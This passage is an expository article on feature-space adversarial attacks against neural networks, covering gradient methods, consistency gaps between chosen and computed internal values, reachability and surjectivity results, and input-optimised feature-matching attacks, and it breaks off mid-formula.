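# Feature-space adversarial attacks and the internal values a network can actually produce

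## What a feature-space attack changes, and what consistency means

A feature-space adversarial attack makes a neural network give a wrong output by choosing or restricting the numbers the network computes between input and output. The attack targets intermediate values that researchers take to encode shapes, textures or styles. Most adversarial attacks change only the input, for example by altering an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Feature-space attacks can produce altered images that look more natural than images with added pixel noise, and researchers also use them to train more robust networks.

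An attacker normally supplies an input, and the network computes everything after that. But an attack that optimises the internal values directly may produce values that the network never computes on any input.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, labelled all the altered images they showed "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06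 reduced accuracy to 0%. The damage depends on the direction of the change, so an attacker needs a way to find a harmful direction.

That way is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small nudge raises the network's loss (its measure of error). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fast method that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a small size and called the result the basic iterative method. One update is

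$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y)) \,\}$$

where x is the original image, x_n the altered image after n steps, y the correct label, J the loss and α the step size. The Clip operation cuts each pixel back to within ε of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is ten steps for ε = 8. A pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the gradient pushes it upward at every step, it reaches 108 after eight steps, and clipping keeps it there for the last two. A pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value.

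Clipping is harmless in pixel space because every grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255 is an image that somebody can feed to the network. Cutting a pixel from 109 back to 108 gives another image, and the next step starts from that one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard benchmark attack, is nearly the same procedure with restarts from many points within the bound, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. When an attack clips values inside the network, there is no guarantee that any image could produce the result.

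All of these methods rely on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change. Kurakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, which makes the gradient easy to compute. They varied the attacker's access to the input. In earlier work, the attacker could feed pixel values directly to the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues instead printed their adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs, a large fraction of which were still misclassified. Neither setting lets the attacker write values into the middle of the network. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can do so on a private copy, as a step in a calculation, and this step is the source of the problem with feature-space attacks.

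### Cutting the network in two

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero. The results are the layer's activations, or features. Once we pick a layer, the network M splits into a front part f, which maps inputs to features, and a back part g, which maps features to outputs:

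$$M(x) = g(f(x))$$

The feature space is the set of all numerically possible values of the activations at that layer, whether or not any input produces them. The reachable set is the subset that f produces from the allowed inputs. A preimage of a feature value h is an input x with f(x) = h.

The split makes sense only if every path from input to output crosses the cut. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, by Xu, Tao and Zhang (CVPR computer-vision conference, 2022), calls the set of values along such a cut a plane. A single layer can hold several planes, for instance one after the multiplication, one after the constants are added and one after the ReLU. The paper's example of a bad cut comes from ResNet, a family of classifiers in which each block adds a shortcut signal to the output of its main path. The values on the main path alone do not form a plane, because the shortcut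 carries the rest of the information and no function g could recover the network's output without it. An attack that bounds only the main-path values leaves the shortcut values unbounded.

At the other extreme, the cut can be at the start of the network. Then f changes nothing, the features are the pixels, and the reachable set is the set of allowed images. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, therefore treat the pixel-space attack as a special case of the feature-space attack. An attacker who respects the pixel bounds cannot choose an impossible value here, but an attacker who changes features deeper in the network can.

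### What the optimiser adjusts

The term "feature-space attack" is ambiguous about what an attack changes. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) uses it for attacks that operate on intermediate representations, without specifying what they optimise. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes latent-space attacks as targeting internal features instead of directly modifying the input. Under that heading, the survey includes one technique that aligns feature representations with those of a target class and another that perturbs features and then reconstructs an input from them. Sorting attacks by the quantity the optimiser adjusts is more useful for determining whether the network can actually produce the resulting values.

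Many attacks change the input and use the features only in the objective. The feature adversaries attack of Sabour and colleagues, which Papernot and colleagues include in their software library, searches for an image x′ whose features at a chosen layer, f(x′), are as close as possible to those of a different image x_t. It minimises ‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖ over images x′ that differ from the original x by at most δ in any pixel. The 2022 attack of Xu and colleagues also updates pixels, with a penalty that grows as the internal values approach their bounds. Every candidate feature value in these attacks is therefore f(x′) for an actual image x′.

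A direct feature attack adjusts the feature values themselves. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, treat g as if it were a network of its own and f(x) as if it were the input. They look for a small change δ to the features that alters the predicted class:

$$\arg\max g(f(x) + \delta) \neq \arg\max g(f(x))$$

Then they look for a change μ to the image that comes as close as possible to reproducing those features:

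$$\mu = \arg\min_{\mu} \lVert f(x+\mu) - (f(x)+\delta) \rVert$$

They alternate between the two steps. They cap the size of δ in proportion to the average shift that adversarial images cause at the same layer, but they don't restrict its direction, and the search for δ uses f only to compute the starting point f(x). Nothing in that step keeps f(x) + δ inside the reachable set. The 2020 style attack of Xu and colleagues chooses features more narrowly, by changing the mean and spread of the activations in each channel, and uses a trained network called a decoder to turn the features back into an image.

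Some of these procedures change the features without ever finding an input that produces them. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the outputs of individual layers and used them to train the layers above. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a language model's activations while it runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) examines whether any prompt could produce the resulting activations.

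The remaining design is easy to mistake for an ordinary input attack. The attacker adjusts the input, but inside a network with an extra operation c between the two halves:

$$\tilde M(x) = g(c(f(x)))$$

If c is a clip that caps a neuron at 6, the optimiser may find an image that drives this neuron to 6.5. In the modified network, g then receives 6, and the attack records a value within its bound. But in the original network, which the attacker set out to fool, g receives 6.5 for the same image. The internal values from an attack through a modified network therefore need checking, even when the attack optimises only pixels.

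### Consistency and the consistency gap

Suppose an attack returns an input x′ and feature values h*. Let f(x′) be the feature values that the unmodified network computes on x′. The attack is consistent if h* = f(x′), and its consistency gap is the distance ‖h* − f(x′)‖.

An input attack with a feature objective has no gap if it reads its features from the unmodified network. For a direct feature attack, the gap is the distance that remains after the attacker fits an input to the chosen features. Xu and colleagues' 2020 definition of a feature-space attack limits this distance. When the altered features are decoded into an image and the image is run through f again, the resulting features must on average lie within a fixed Euclidean distance of the altered ones. Because the limit applies to the average, a particular image may still have a large gap. For an attack through a modified network,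 the gap is the distance between c(f(x′)) and f(x′), which is 0.5 in the clipping example.

Three practical points affect how to measure it.

- The final input is the one the attacker delivers. Papernot and colleagues mention perturbations so small that an 8-bit image file does not capture them, so an attack that is consistent in high-precision arithmetic can acquire a gap when somebody saves the image.
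- A gap of 0.5 has no fixed meaning across neurons or layers. Xu and colleagues argue that a change of 1.0 in an activation implies a very different change in what people perceive when the activation starts at 0 than when it starts at 15.
- It has to be clear which network is the unmodified one. The 2022 attack can bound features in one network, the reference model, while trying to fool another, the target model. Consistency then concerns the reference model, where the bounded values live, and misclassification concerns the target.

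The idea of checking internal values against "the original model" comes from a comparison of optimisation methods in the supplement to that 2022 paper, by Xu, Tao and Zhang. The same passage appears in an earlier preprint, *D2B* (2020). Their stated reason for the check is that some optimisation methods insert operations such as clipping, which change the flow of data through the model. Their wording is slightly looser than the definition above, because asking whether the target values "can be produced in the *original model*" could mean by some input or by the input that the attack actually found.

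### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The chosen internal values are reachable if some allowed input produces them. The attack is consistent if its own final input produces them, and it succeeds if the unmodified network misclassifies that input. People tend to confuse these three properties, and a toy network shows how much they can differ.

Let the input be a single number x, let f(x) = (x, 2x), and let g output class B when the features sum to more than 1.4 and class A otherwise. The clean input is 0.4. Its features, (0.4, 0.8), sum to 1.2, so g outputs A. We take A to be the right label for every input in this example. The attacker may move x anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

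A direct feature attack now picks the features (0.9, 0.8), which add up to 1.7, so g outputs B. No input has these features, because f always makes the second number twice the first. The attacker looks for the input whose features are closest to them and finds x′ = 0.5, where the network computes (0.5, 1.0). These differ from the chosen features, but they add up to 1.5, so the unmodified network also outputs B. The attack therefore succeeds even though it fails on both reachability and consistency.

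The table sets this case beside three others. In all four, the chosen features make g output B.

| Chosen features | Final input | Features M computes | Gap | Reachable? | Consistent? | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.50 | (0.50, 1.00) | 0.45 | No | No | Yes |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 0.46 | (0.46, 0.92) | 0.27 | No | No | No |
| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.45, search stopped early | (0.45, 0.90) | 0.11 | Yes | No | No |
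| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.50 | (0.50, 1.00) | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attack with the largest gap in the table succeeds, and the failed attacks have smaller gaps. The outcome depends on which side of the class boundary f(x′) falls, and the size of the gap alone does not determine that. Reachability also depends on the threat model. The features (0.9, 1.8) have a preimage, x = 0.9, but this attacker is not allowed to use it.

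Some of the answers imply others. If the final input is allowed and produces the chosen values, those values are reachable. If the attack is consistent and g misclassifies the chosen features, the attack succeeds, because M(x′) = g(f(x′)) = g(h*). Consistency is useful because whatever the attacker established about g on the chosen features also holds for the whole network on x′. Without consistency, the attacker has to test the final input separately, as the 2020 style attack does by running the decoded image through the target model. This test is worthwhile in any case, since even the plain pixel methods of Kurakin and colleagues don't guarantee that the finished image will be misclassified.

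The questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. Running the unmodified network once on x′ is enough to determine both consistency and success. Reachability can be much harder to determine. Finding one preimage proves that a value is reachable, but a search can miss a preimage that exists, so proving that a value is unreachable usually requires an argument about f itself.

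## Why some internal values have no input that produces them

A layer computes all its features from the same input numbers by a fixed rule, so it cannot set them independently. A direct feature attack, however, can set each feature freely. There are several separate reasons a network cannot produce certain values, and more than one applies to most layers of an image classifier.

### More features than inputs

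*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a family of image classifiers that take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input contains 150,528 numbers. The first layer applies 64 filters (small grids of weights) at every pixel position and produces 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 activations, about 21 for each input number. An attacker who edits these activations directly can adjust about three million more numbers than one who edits the image.

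When an ordinary network's feature space has more dimensions than its input, the features of all possible images fill zero volume in that space, just as a line drawn on a page has length but no area. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee this, since a Peano curve is continuous and depends on a single number, yet passes through every point of a square. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves it for any function that alternates affine steps (multiply by weights, add constants) with pointwise functions such as ReLU or the sigmoid. The outputs of such a function lie in a countable collection of surfaces, none with more dimensions than the input. The paper studies image generators, which expand a short random vector into an image, but the same mathematics applies to networks that turn images into features.

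VGG also contains max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2 × 2 window, and the lemma does not list these. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* gives a broader result (2020) for Lipschitz functions, whose outputs never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. Affine steps, ReLU and max-pooling all have this property. A count shows why it is enough. Cut an input cube with n dimensions into kⁿ small cubes of side 1/k. The function sends each small cube into a region whose width is at most some constant divided by k, so in a feature space with m dimensions the region's volume is at most C/kᵐ for some constant C. The regions together have a volume of at most

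$$k^n \cdot \frac{C}{k^m} = C\,k^{\,n-m}$$

which shrinks to zero as k grows, provided that m is larger than n.

Further into VGG, pooling shrinks the grid faster than the number of filters grows, and the argument eventually stops applying.

| Place in VGG | Size | Features | Features per input number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional block | 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 21.3 |
| Second block | 112 × 112 × 128 | 1,605,632 | 10.7 |
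| Third block | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 5.3 |
| Fourth block | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 2.7 |
| Fifth block | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 | 0.67 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.03 |

In the first four blocks, randomly perturbing the features will, with probability 1, give values that no input can produce. From the fifth block on, counting dimensions no longer proves that any values are unreachable, so if some are, it must be for another reason.

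A target outside the reachable set may still have a tiny consistency gap, because a set with zero volume can pass close to every point. Fine ruled lines, for example, cover none of a page's area, yet every point on the page is close to one of them. In practice the reachable set is even sparser than zero volume implies, because there are finitely many 8-bit images and so finitely many feature values at any layer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* starts by counting text prompts in a similar way.

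### Signs, overlaps and shared weights

If the cut comes right after a ReLU, no feature can be negative. Xu and colleagues plotted one such feature in a ResNet over the whole training set and found a dense spread of positive values and none below zero. Suppose an attack subtracts 0.3 from a feature whose value is 0.1. No input produces the result, −0.2, but g can still compute an output from it. If the next layer gives this feature a weight of −2, the impossible value adds 0.4 to a sum that the feature could otherwise only lower or leave unchanged. The attacker can avoid this by clipping at zero or by making the cut just before the ReLU, where negative values are normal, but neither step guarantees that some input produces the resulting values.

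Each first-layer activation in VGG, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of the 27 numbers in a 3 × 3 colour patch, plus a constant. All 64 filters at a position use the same 27 numbers, so their activations have at most 27 degrees of freedom and must satisfy at least 37 independent linear equations. The equations are the same at every position because a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere. The overlap between patches restricts the activations further. Adjacent patches share 18 of their 27 numbers, so the 128 activations at two adjacent positions are computed from only 36 numbers.

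The conflict is easy to see in a simpler layer, where two filters each read two adjacent pixels in a row. The first filter copies the left pixel and the second copies the right. The second filter's output at position 5 is therefore pixel 6, and so is the first filter's output at position 6. If an attack raises one of these outputs and leaves the other unchanged, no input can produce the result, because pixel 6 would need two values at once. Real filters mix their pixels, so the equations involve many activations, but the conflict still arises because different outputs depend on the same pixels.

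Xu and colleagues attribute cases where a direct feature attack settles on values that no input reproduces to "strong correlations across inner values", but they do not test this explanation separately. A correlation in the training data makes a combination of features rare, whereas an exact equation excludes it for every image. For example, if features for whiskers and pointed ears usually occur together in photographs, an attacker can still draw a picture with only one of them.

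### Limits on the input

Even if a layer had none of these restrictions, the attacker would still have to stay within the legal pixel range and the perturbation budget. A continuous network maps a closed, bounded set of inputs to a bounded set of features, so no allowed input can produce large enough feature values. The budget narrows the range further. If each input number can change by at most 8, and the absolute weights of a first-layer filter sum to 3, the filter's output before the ReLU can change by at most 24. Interval bounds, which certification methods use, extend this calculation to later layers.

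A combination of feature values may have no input that produces it, even when each value is possible on its own. Suppose the input is a pair (x₁, x₂), with each number between −1 and 1, and the features are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each feature can take any value from −2 to 2. But the sum reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the difference only at (1, −1), so no allowed input gives the features (2, 2). The reachable combinations form a diamond that covers half of the square of values from −2 to 2.

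This toy layer has as many features as inputs, no ReLU and no equation relating its features. It is also injective, so different inputs always give different features. The features (2, 2) have a preimage, (2, 0), which is ruled out only because its x₁ is over the limit. An attacker with twice the budget could produce these features.

### Layers that fix the length of their output

Many networks, including nearly all current language models, contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, worked out what this does to a model's possible outputs. For a vector x with d entries, the common root-mean-square version computes

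$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{mean}(x^2)}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving ε aside, the output always has length √d. The input (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13), which has length √2 ≈ 1.41. The input (6, 8) gives exactly the same output. An attack that adds 1 to the first output gets (1.85, 1.13), with length 2.17, and no input to the layer produces that. All the outputs lie on a sphere, which learned scale factors then stretch into an ellipsoid.

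Trained models follow this restriction closely enough that their outputs can identify them. A language model's final scores for the possible next tokens are an affine function of its last normalised vector, so they also lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape differs from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues measured how far outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss were from each model's ellipsoid. Every output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that generated it than to any other. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

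The constant ε loosens the restriction slightly. If the input has mean square q, the output's length is √d multiplied by √(q/(q + ε)), which is always less than √d. With q = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the output falls short of the sphere by about five parts in a million. An input very close to zero would give a much shorter output, so the layer on its own can produce any vector inside the sphere. In practice, its outputs stay close to the sphere only if the rest of the network never produces such inputs for it.

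An attacker who knows the weights can rescale altered features to the right length. Like clipping at zero, this satisfies one condition but does not guarantee the others.

### A worked example with two features

A network with one input and two features shows how these causes interact. Let

$$f(x) = (\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$$

and let the allowed inputs run from 0 to 1. The back part g adds the two features, h₁ and h₂, and reports class B if the sum exceeds 1.5. Otherwise it reports class A.

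The attacker starts from x = 0.5, where the features are (0.5, 0.5). Their sum is 1, so the network outputs A. A direct feature attack raises both features to (0.8, 0.8), since increasing either one moves the result towards B. The sum is then 1.6, and g outputs B.

No input produces these features. The first feature equals 0.8 only if x = 0.8, and the second equals 0.8 only if x = 0.2. For every x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, and

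$$h_1 + h_2 = x + (1-x) = 1$$

The reachable set is thus the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The network assigns class A to every point on it, so this attacker cannot reach class B by any method.

Suppose the attacker nevertheless looks for the input whose features come closest to the target. The squared distance is

$$(x-0.8)^2 + (1-x-0.8)^2 = (x-0.8)^2 + (x-0.2)^2$$

and it is smallest halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, at x = 0.5. That is the original input. The attack moved the features at a right angle to the reachable set, so fitting an input to them undoes the whole change. The remaining distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, which is the consistency gap.

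If the attacker can instead use any real number as input, x = 1.6 gives the features (1.6, 0), which sum to 1.6, and the unmodified network outputs B. The state (0.8, 0.8) still has no preimage, because its two features require different values of x. So even when one internal state is unreachable, a different, reachable state can produce the same wrong answer. The attacker's fitting step would not find x = 1.6, because x = 0.5 remains the closest match to (0.8, 0.8) among all real inputs.

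The ReLUs that make negative features unreachable also make class B reachable. Without them, the features would be x and 1 − x, which sum to 1 for every real x, so no input would give class B. At x = 1.6, for example, the second feature would be −0.6 and would cancel the excess in the first. The ReLU replaces −0.6 with zero, so the excess remains.

### Which layers can produce any value

A map is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input. If a network's front part f were surjective and every input were allowed, every feature value would be reachable. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) asked in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* which building blocks of modern networks are surjective. Blocks can be studied one at a time because a chain of surjective maps is surjective.

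Many layers cannot produce every output for some choices of weights. If all the weights in an attention layer are zero, for example, it outputs zero whatever the input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call an architecture *almost always surjective* if, for all parameter settings outside a set of zero volume, the network can produce all outputs outside a set of zero volume. They argue that training is random enough that it is exceedingly unlikely to end at one of the exceptional settings. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary training, but less so when engineers deliberately set many weights to exactly zero.

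Their central theorem needs neither exception. It concerns the arrangement known as Pre-LayerNorm, which GPT-style transformers use throughout. Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, rescales the result to length √d, and then multiplies by learned factors γ and adds learned constants β. A Pre-LayerNorm block applies some continuous function φ to the normalised vector and adds the original vector back:

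$$B(x) = x + \varphi(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

B is surjective for every continuous φ that maps d-dimensional vectors to d-dimensional vectors. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a closed ball to itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself.

1. The normalised vector never has length greater than √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖. So φ only ever receives vectors from a closed ball of limited size. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so there is a finite number M with ‖φ(LN(x))‖ ≤ M for every x.
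2. Choose any target y. We need an x with x + φ(LN(x)) = y, which is the same as x = y − φ(LN(x)). Define F(x) = y − φ(LN(x)). A solution is then a point that F leaves where it was.
3. Let R = M + ‖y‖ + 1. By the triangle inequality, ‖F(x)‖ ≤ ‖y‖ + M < R for every x. In particular, F sends the ball of radius R into itself.
4. Brouwer's theorem gives a point x* in that ball with F(x*) = x*. Rearranging gives B(x*) = y. Since y was arbitrary, B reaches everything.

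The idea can be drawn on a graph when x is a single number instead of a vector. If B(x) never differs from x by more than M, then B(x) is at most y when x = y − M and at least y when x = y + M. If B is continuous, B(x) therefore equals y for some x from y − M to y + M.

The proof requires F to be continuous on the whole ball, so the small constant ε in the normalisation matters. Jiang and Haghtalab omit ε from their formula, which then divides by zero when all entries of x are equal. Real implementations include it, which makes the normalisation continuous and bounded. The proof uses no other properties of normalisation, so it also covers the root-mean-square version.

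This result is compatible with the normalisation layer's sphere because the two apply at different points in the network. In a Pre-LayerNorm block, the original x bypasses the normalisation and can be as large as needed. Immediately after a normalisation layer, with no bypass, every value is confined to the sphere. Post-LayerNorm, an older arrangement, normalises after adding x back, so it cannot reach the full space. VGG has neither bypasses nor layer normalisation, so the theorem does not apply to its first layer.

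Other layers, such as softmax attention without its surrounding block, are not almost always surjective. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions. At the first position, attention outputs a transformed copy of the first input. At the second, it outputs a weighted average of the transformed first and second inputs, with weights that depend exponentially on how well the inputs match. For a sizeable set of parameters, a large second input gets a weight that shrinks faster than the input grows. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for these parameters, the second output must stay bounded if the first is small.

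Single numbers make this concrete. Let the first input be 0, let the transformation leave its input unchanged, and let an input a match itself with score −a². The second output is then

$$b_2 = \frac{a}{e^{a^2}+1}$$

The second output peaks at about 0.28, when the second input a is about 0.86, and falls to 0.04 at a = 2. So no second input makes attention output 0 followed by 1.

Two-layer networks with ReLU fail to produce some values for a simpler reason. Each output of the second layer is a constant plus a weighted sum of non-negative numbers, so if all its weights are positive, it can never fall below that constant. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the hidden values can't go below about −0.17, so an output with all positive weights still has a lower limit.

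"Not almost always surjective" means only that the failures occupy some positive volume of parameter space, which can be very small. If the signs of the weights were coin flips, all 20 weights for one output would be positive about once in a million times, and far less often in real layers, which often have thousands of hidden neurons. Other parameter settings may also fail, but the all-positive ones are enough for the proof.

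There is also no quick general test for whether a particular trained network is surjective, meaning that every possible output value has an input that produces it. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this, under standard assumptions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) strengthens the result for networks with two or more layers. If a widely held conjecture about logic problems is true, the running time of any such test must include the size of the network's description raised to a power that grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. That makes testing an image classifier with 150,528 inputs infeasible in the worst case.

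### What the positive theorems assume about the input

In the Pre-LayerNorm theorem, x can be any real vector, with no limit on its size. An attacker on an image classifier must keep pixel values within a fixed range and usually has a limit on how much they can change the image. Someone typing a prompt can only choose from a discrete set of tokens, each of which the language model converts to a fixed vector. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their results assume direct control over those vectors. The theorem is therefore compatible with every unreachable value in the worked example, where class B either never occurred or occurred at x = 1.6, depending on which inputs were allowed.

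The proof shows roughly where the required input lies. Since x* = y − φ(LN(x*)), x* is within M of the target y. But M depends on the trained weights and may be large, and these distances add up across a chain of blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that training tends to leave some directions in which a layer responds only weakly. An output in such a direction may still have a preimage, but that input may have to be enormous or quite unlike normal inputs.

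In tests on GPT-2, an early language model, gradient descent found suitable inputs for all 45 target output sequences. The procedure adjusted the input vectors one position at a time, with 200 steps for each, and took about ten seconds per token. The targets were 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. So the theorem's inputs can be found in practice for GPT-2, as long as the attacker can write arbitrary vectors into the model's first layer.

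When an attacker can freely choose only some of a transformer's inputs, some internal values can become unreachable again. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer that receives a sequence of vectors, outputs a vector b₁, and then takes b₁ as its next input to produce b₂. The attacker can choose any vectors for the original sequence but does not control the second step. Each block can move a vector only a limited distance, so b₂ always lies within some fixed distance C of b₁. For every setting of the weights, no input sequence produces a pair of outputs further apart than C.

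## Attacks that optimise the input towards a feature target

An attacker can avoid unreachable feature values by changing the input instead of setting features directly. The features appear only in the loss that the optimiser tries to reduce.

### Why these attacks are consistent

One step of such an attack on an image classifier goes like this:

1. Run the unmodified network on the current image x′ up to the chosen layer, which gives f(x′).
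2. Compute a loss from f(x′), such as its distance from some target features.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
4. Move the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and cut them back to the allowed range.

After the last step, the attacker runs the network once more and reports the features h* = f(x′). The consistency gap is zero for any loss, optimiser or network, because h* is computed from x′.

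The argument depends only on the forward pass. Attackers can smooth the gradient, rescale it or replace it with a rough estimate, because it only determines which image to try next. A poor gradient leads to a worse image, but the network still computes the features from that image. However, an extra operation between the input and the chosen layer changes the values in step 1. If a program saves the features from step 1 and then returns the image from step 4 without running the network on it again, the saved features belong to the previous image and differ slightly from those of the returned image.

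The attack reports the features of the input it finds, which can differ from the target features. In the earlier toy network f(x) = (x, 2x), g outputs class B if the features sum to more than 1.4, and the attacker may choose x between 0.2 and 0.6. If the target is (0.9, 1.8), the features of the forbidden input 0.9, the closest the attacker can get is x′ = 0.6, with features (0.6, 1.2). These are 0.67 away from the target, but the consistency gap is zero because the network produces them at x′. They sum to 1.8, so the attack succeeds.

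### Matching the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made a classifier's inner layers respond to one image almost as they respond to another. This is the feature adversaries attack described earlier, which changes each pixel of a source image x by less than δ to match the features of an unrelated guide image x_t:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\ \lVert f(z) - f(x_t) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that}\quad \lVert z - x \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

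The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method as a modified version of the attack by Szegedy and colleagues that applies the loss to an inner layer instead of the output.

Sabour and colleagues optimised with L-BFGS-B, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. It also accepts a lower and upper limit for each variable, which suits the pixel bound. They set δ to 10, on the scale from 0 to 255, for most experiments.

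The guide is a real image, so its features have a preimage. But the guide is far outside the pixel bound, so the attacker needs a different image, within the bound, with nearly the same features. How close the attack gets depends heavily on the layer. The table gives the average distance from the altered image's features to the guide's, as a fraction of the source's starting distance. The network is Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet.

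| δ | Late layer (FC7, 4,096 features) | Early layer (Conv2, 186,624 features) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The number of features alone does not seem to explain the poor match at the early layer, because a nearby layer with only 43,264 features gave almost the same fractions. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the relation between a layer's size and the distance reached is not straightforward.

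The altered image's features never match the guide's exactly, but they come close enough to change the predicted label. In 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, with FC7 as the target layer and δ = 10, the network never gave the altered image the source's label. In 95 pairs it gave the guide's label, although the loss did not use labels. In 71 pairs, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space.

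A variant of the experiment shows why step 1 needs the real network. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. To test this, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network's features with a linear approximation around the source image:

$$f(z) \approx f(x) + J\,(z - x)$$

where J is the matrix that gives each feature's response to a small change in each pixel. The optimiser still adjusted nothing but pixels. However, it now worked with feature values that the network would not produce, and the real features of the resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide's. Allowing larger pixel changes no longer guaranteed a closer match, either, since the approximation is only reliable near the source.

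### Later objectives

Researchers have since changed the loss applied to the features while still optimising only the input. The four designs below date from 2019 to 2021. Their results compare attacks on classifiers from that period, so they don't measure what today's attacks can do. The general technique is still current, as its inclusion in the 2025 survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* shows.

**Activation Attack.** In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues kept the guide image but wanted to fool networks the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker optimises the image on their own network, then submits it to the network they want to fool. L-BFGS required a lot of computation, so Inkawhich and colleagues instead took ten steps along the sign of an accumulated gradient. They chose as the guide the target-class image whose features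 were furthest from those of the source image.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, images that the Activation Attack optimised on a DenseNet-121 made a ResNet-50 output the chosen class 75.13% of the time, compared with 42.53% for the best of three attacks on the output layer. The advantage did not carry over to ImageNet, where the Activation Attack produced the chosen class only 2.57% of the time, although it caused many more errors of other kinds than the other attacks. Consistency here concerns the DenseNet, whose features the attacker optimised, and establishes nothing about the ResNet's output, so the attacker has to test the ResNet separately.

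**Intermediate Level Attack.** A loss can also reward movement in a direction. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an image x′ that another attack has already produced. They then look for a new image x″ that maximises

$$(f(x'') - f(x)) \cdot (f(x') - f(x))$$

This product grows as the features of x″ move further from those of the clean image in the direction that x′ took. A direct feature attack could also increase it by extending the straight line from f(x) through f(x′), but the network may be unable to produce the points further along that line. Here the features can leave the line where necessary, because the loss measures only their movement in the line's direction.

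Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 as the attacker's network. Twenty steps of a standard momentum attack reduced the accuracy of a separate GoogLeNet to 45.1%. Using ten steps of the standard attack to find the direction and ten more to follow it reduced accuracy to 37.7%.

**Feature Disruptive Attack.** Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, dropped the target altogether. At each position in a layer, their attack compares the clean image's activations with their mean across the channels. It then tries to lower those that were above the mean and raise those that were below. If the clean activations at one position are 0, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2, so the loss pushes the 6 down and the other three up. For layer i, the quantity to increase is

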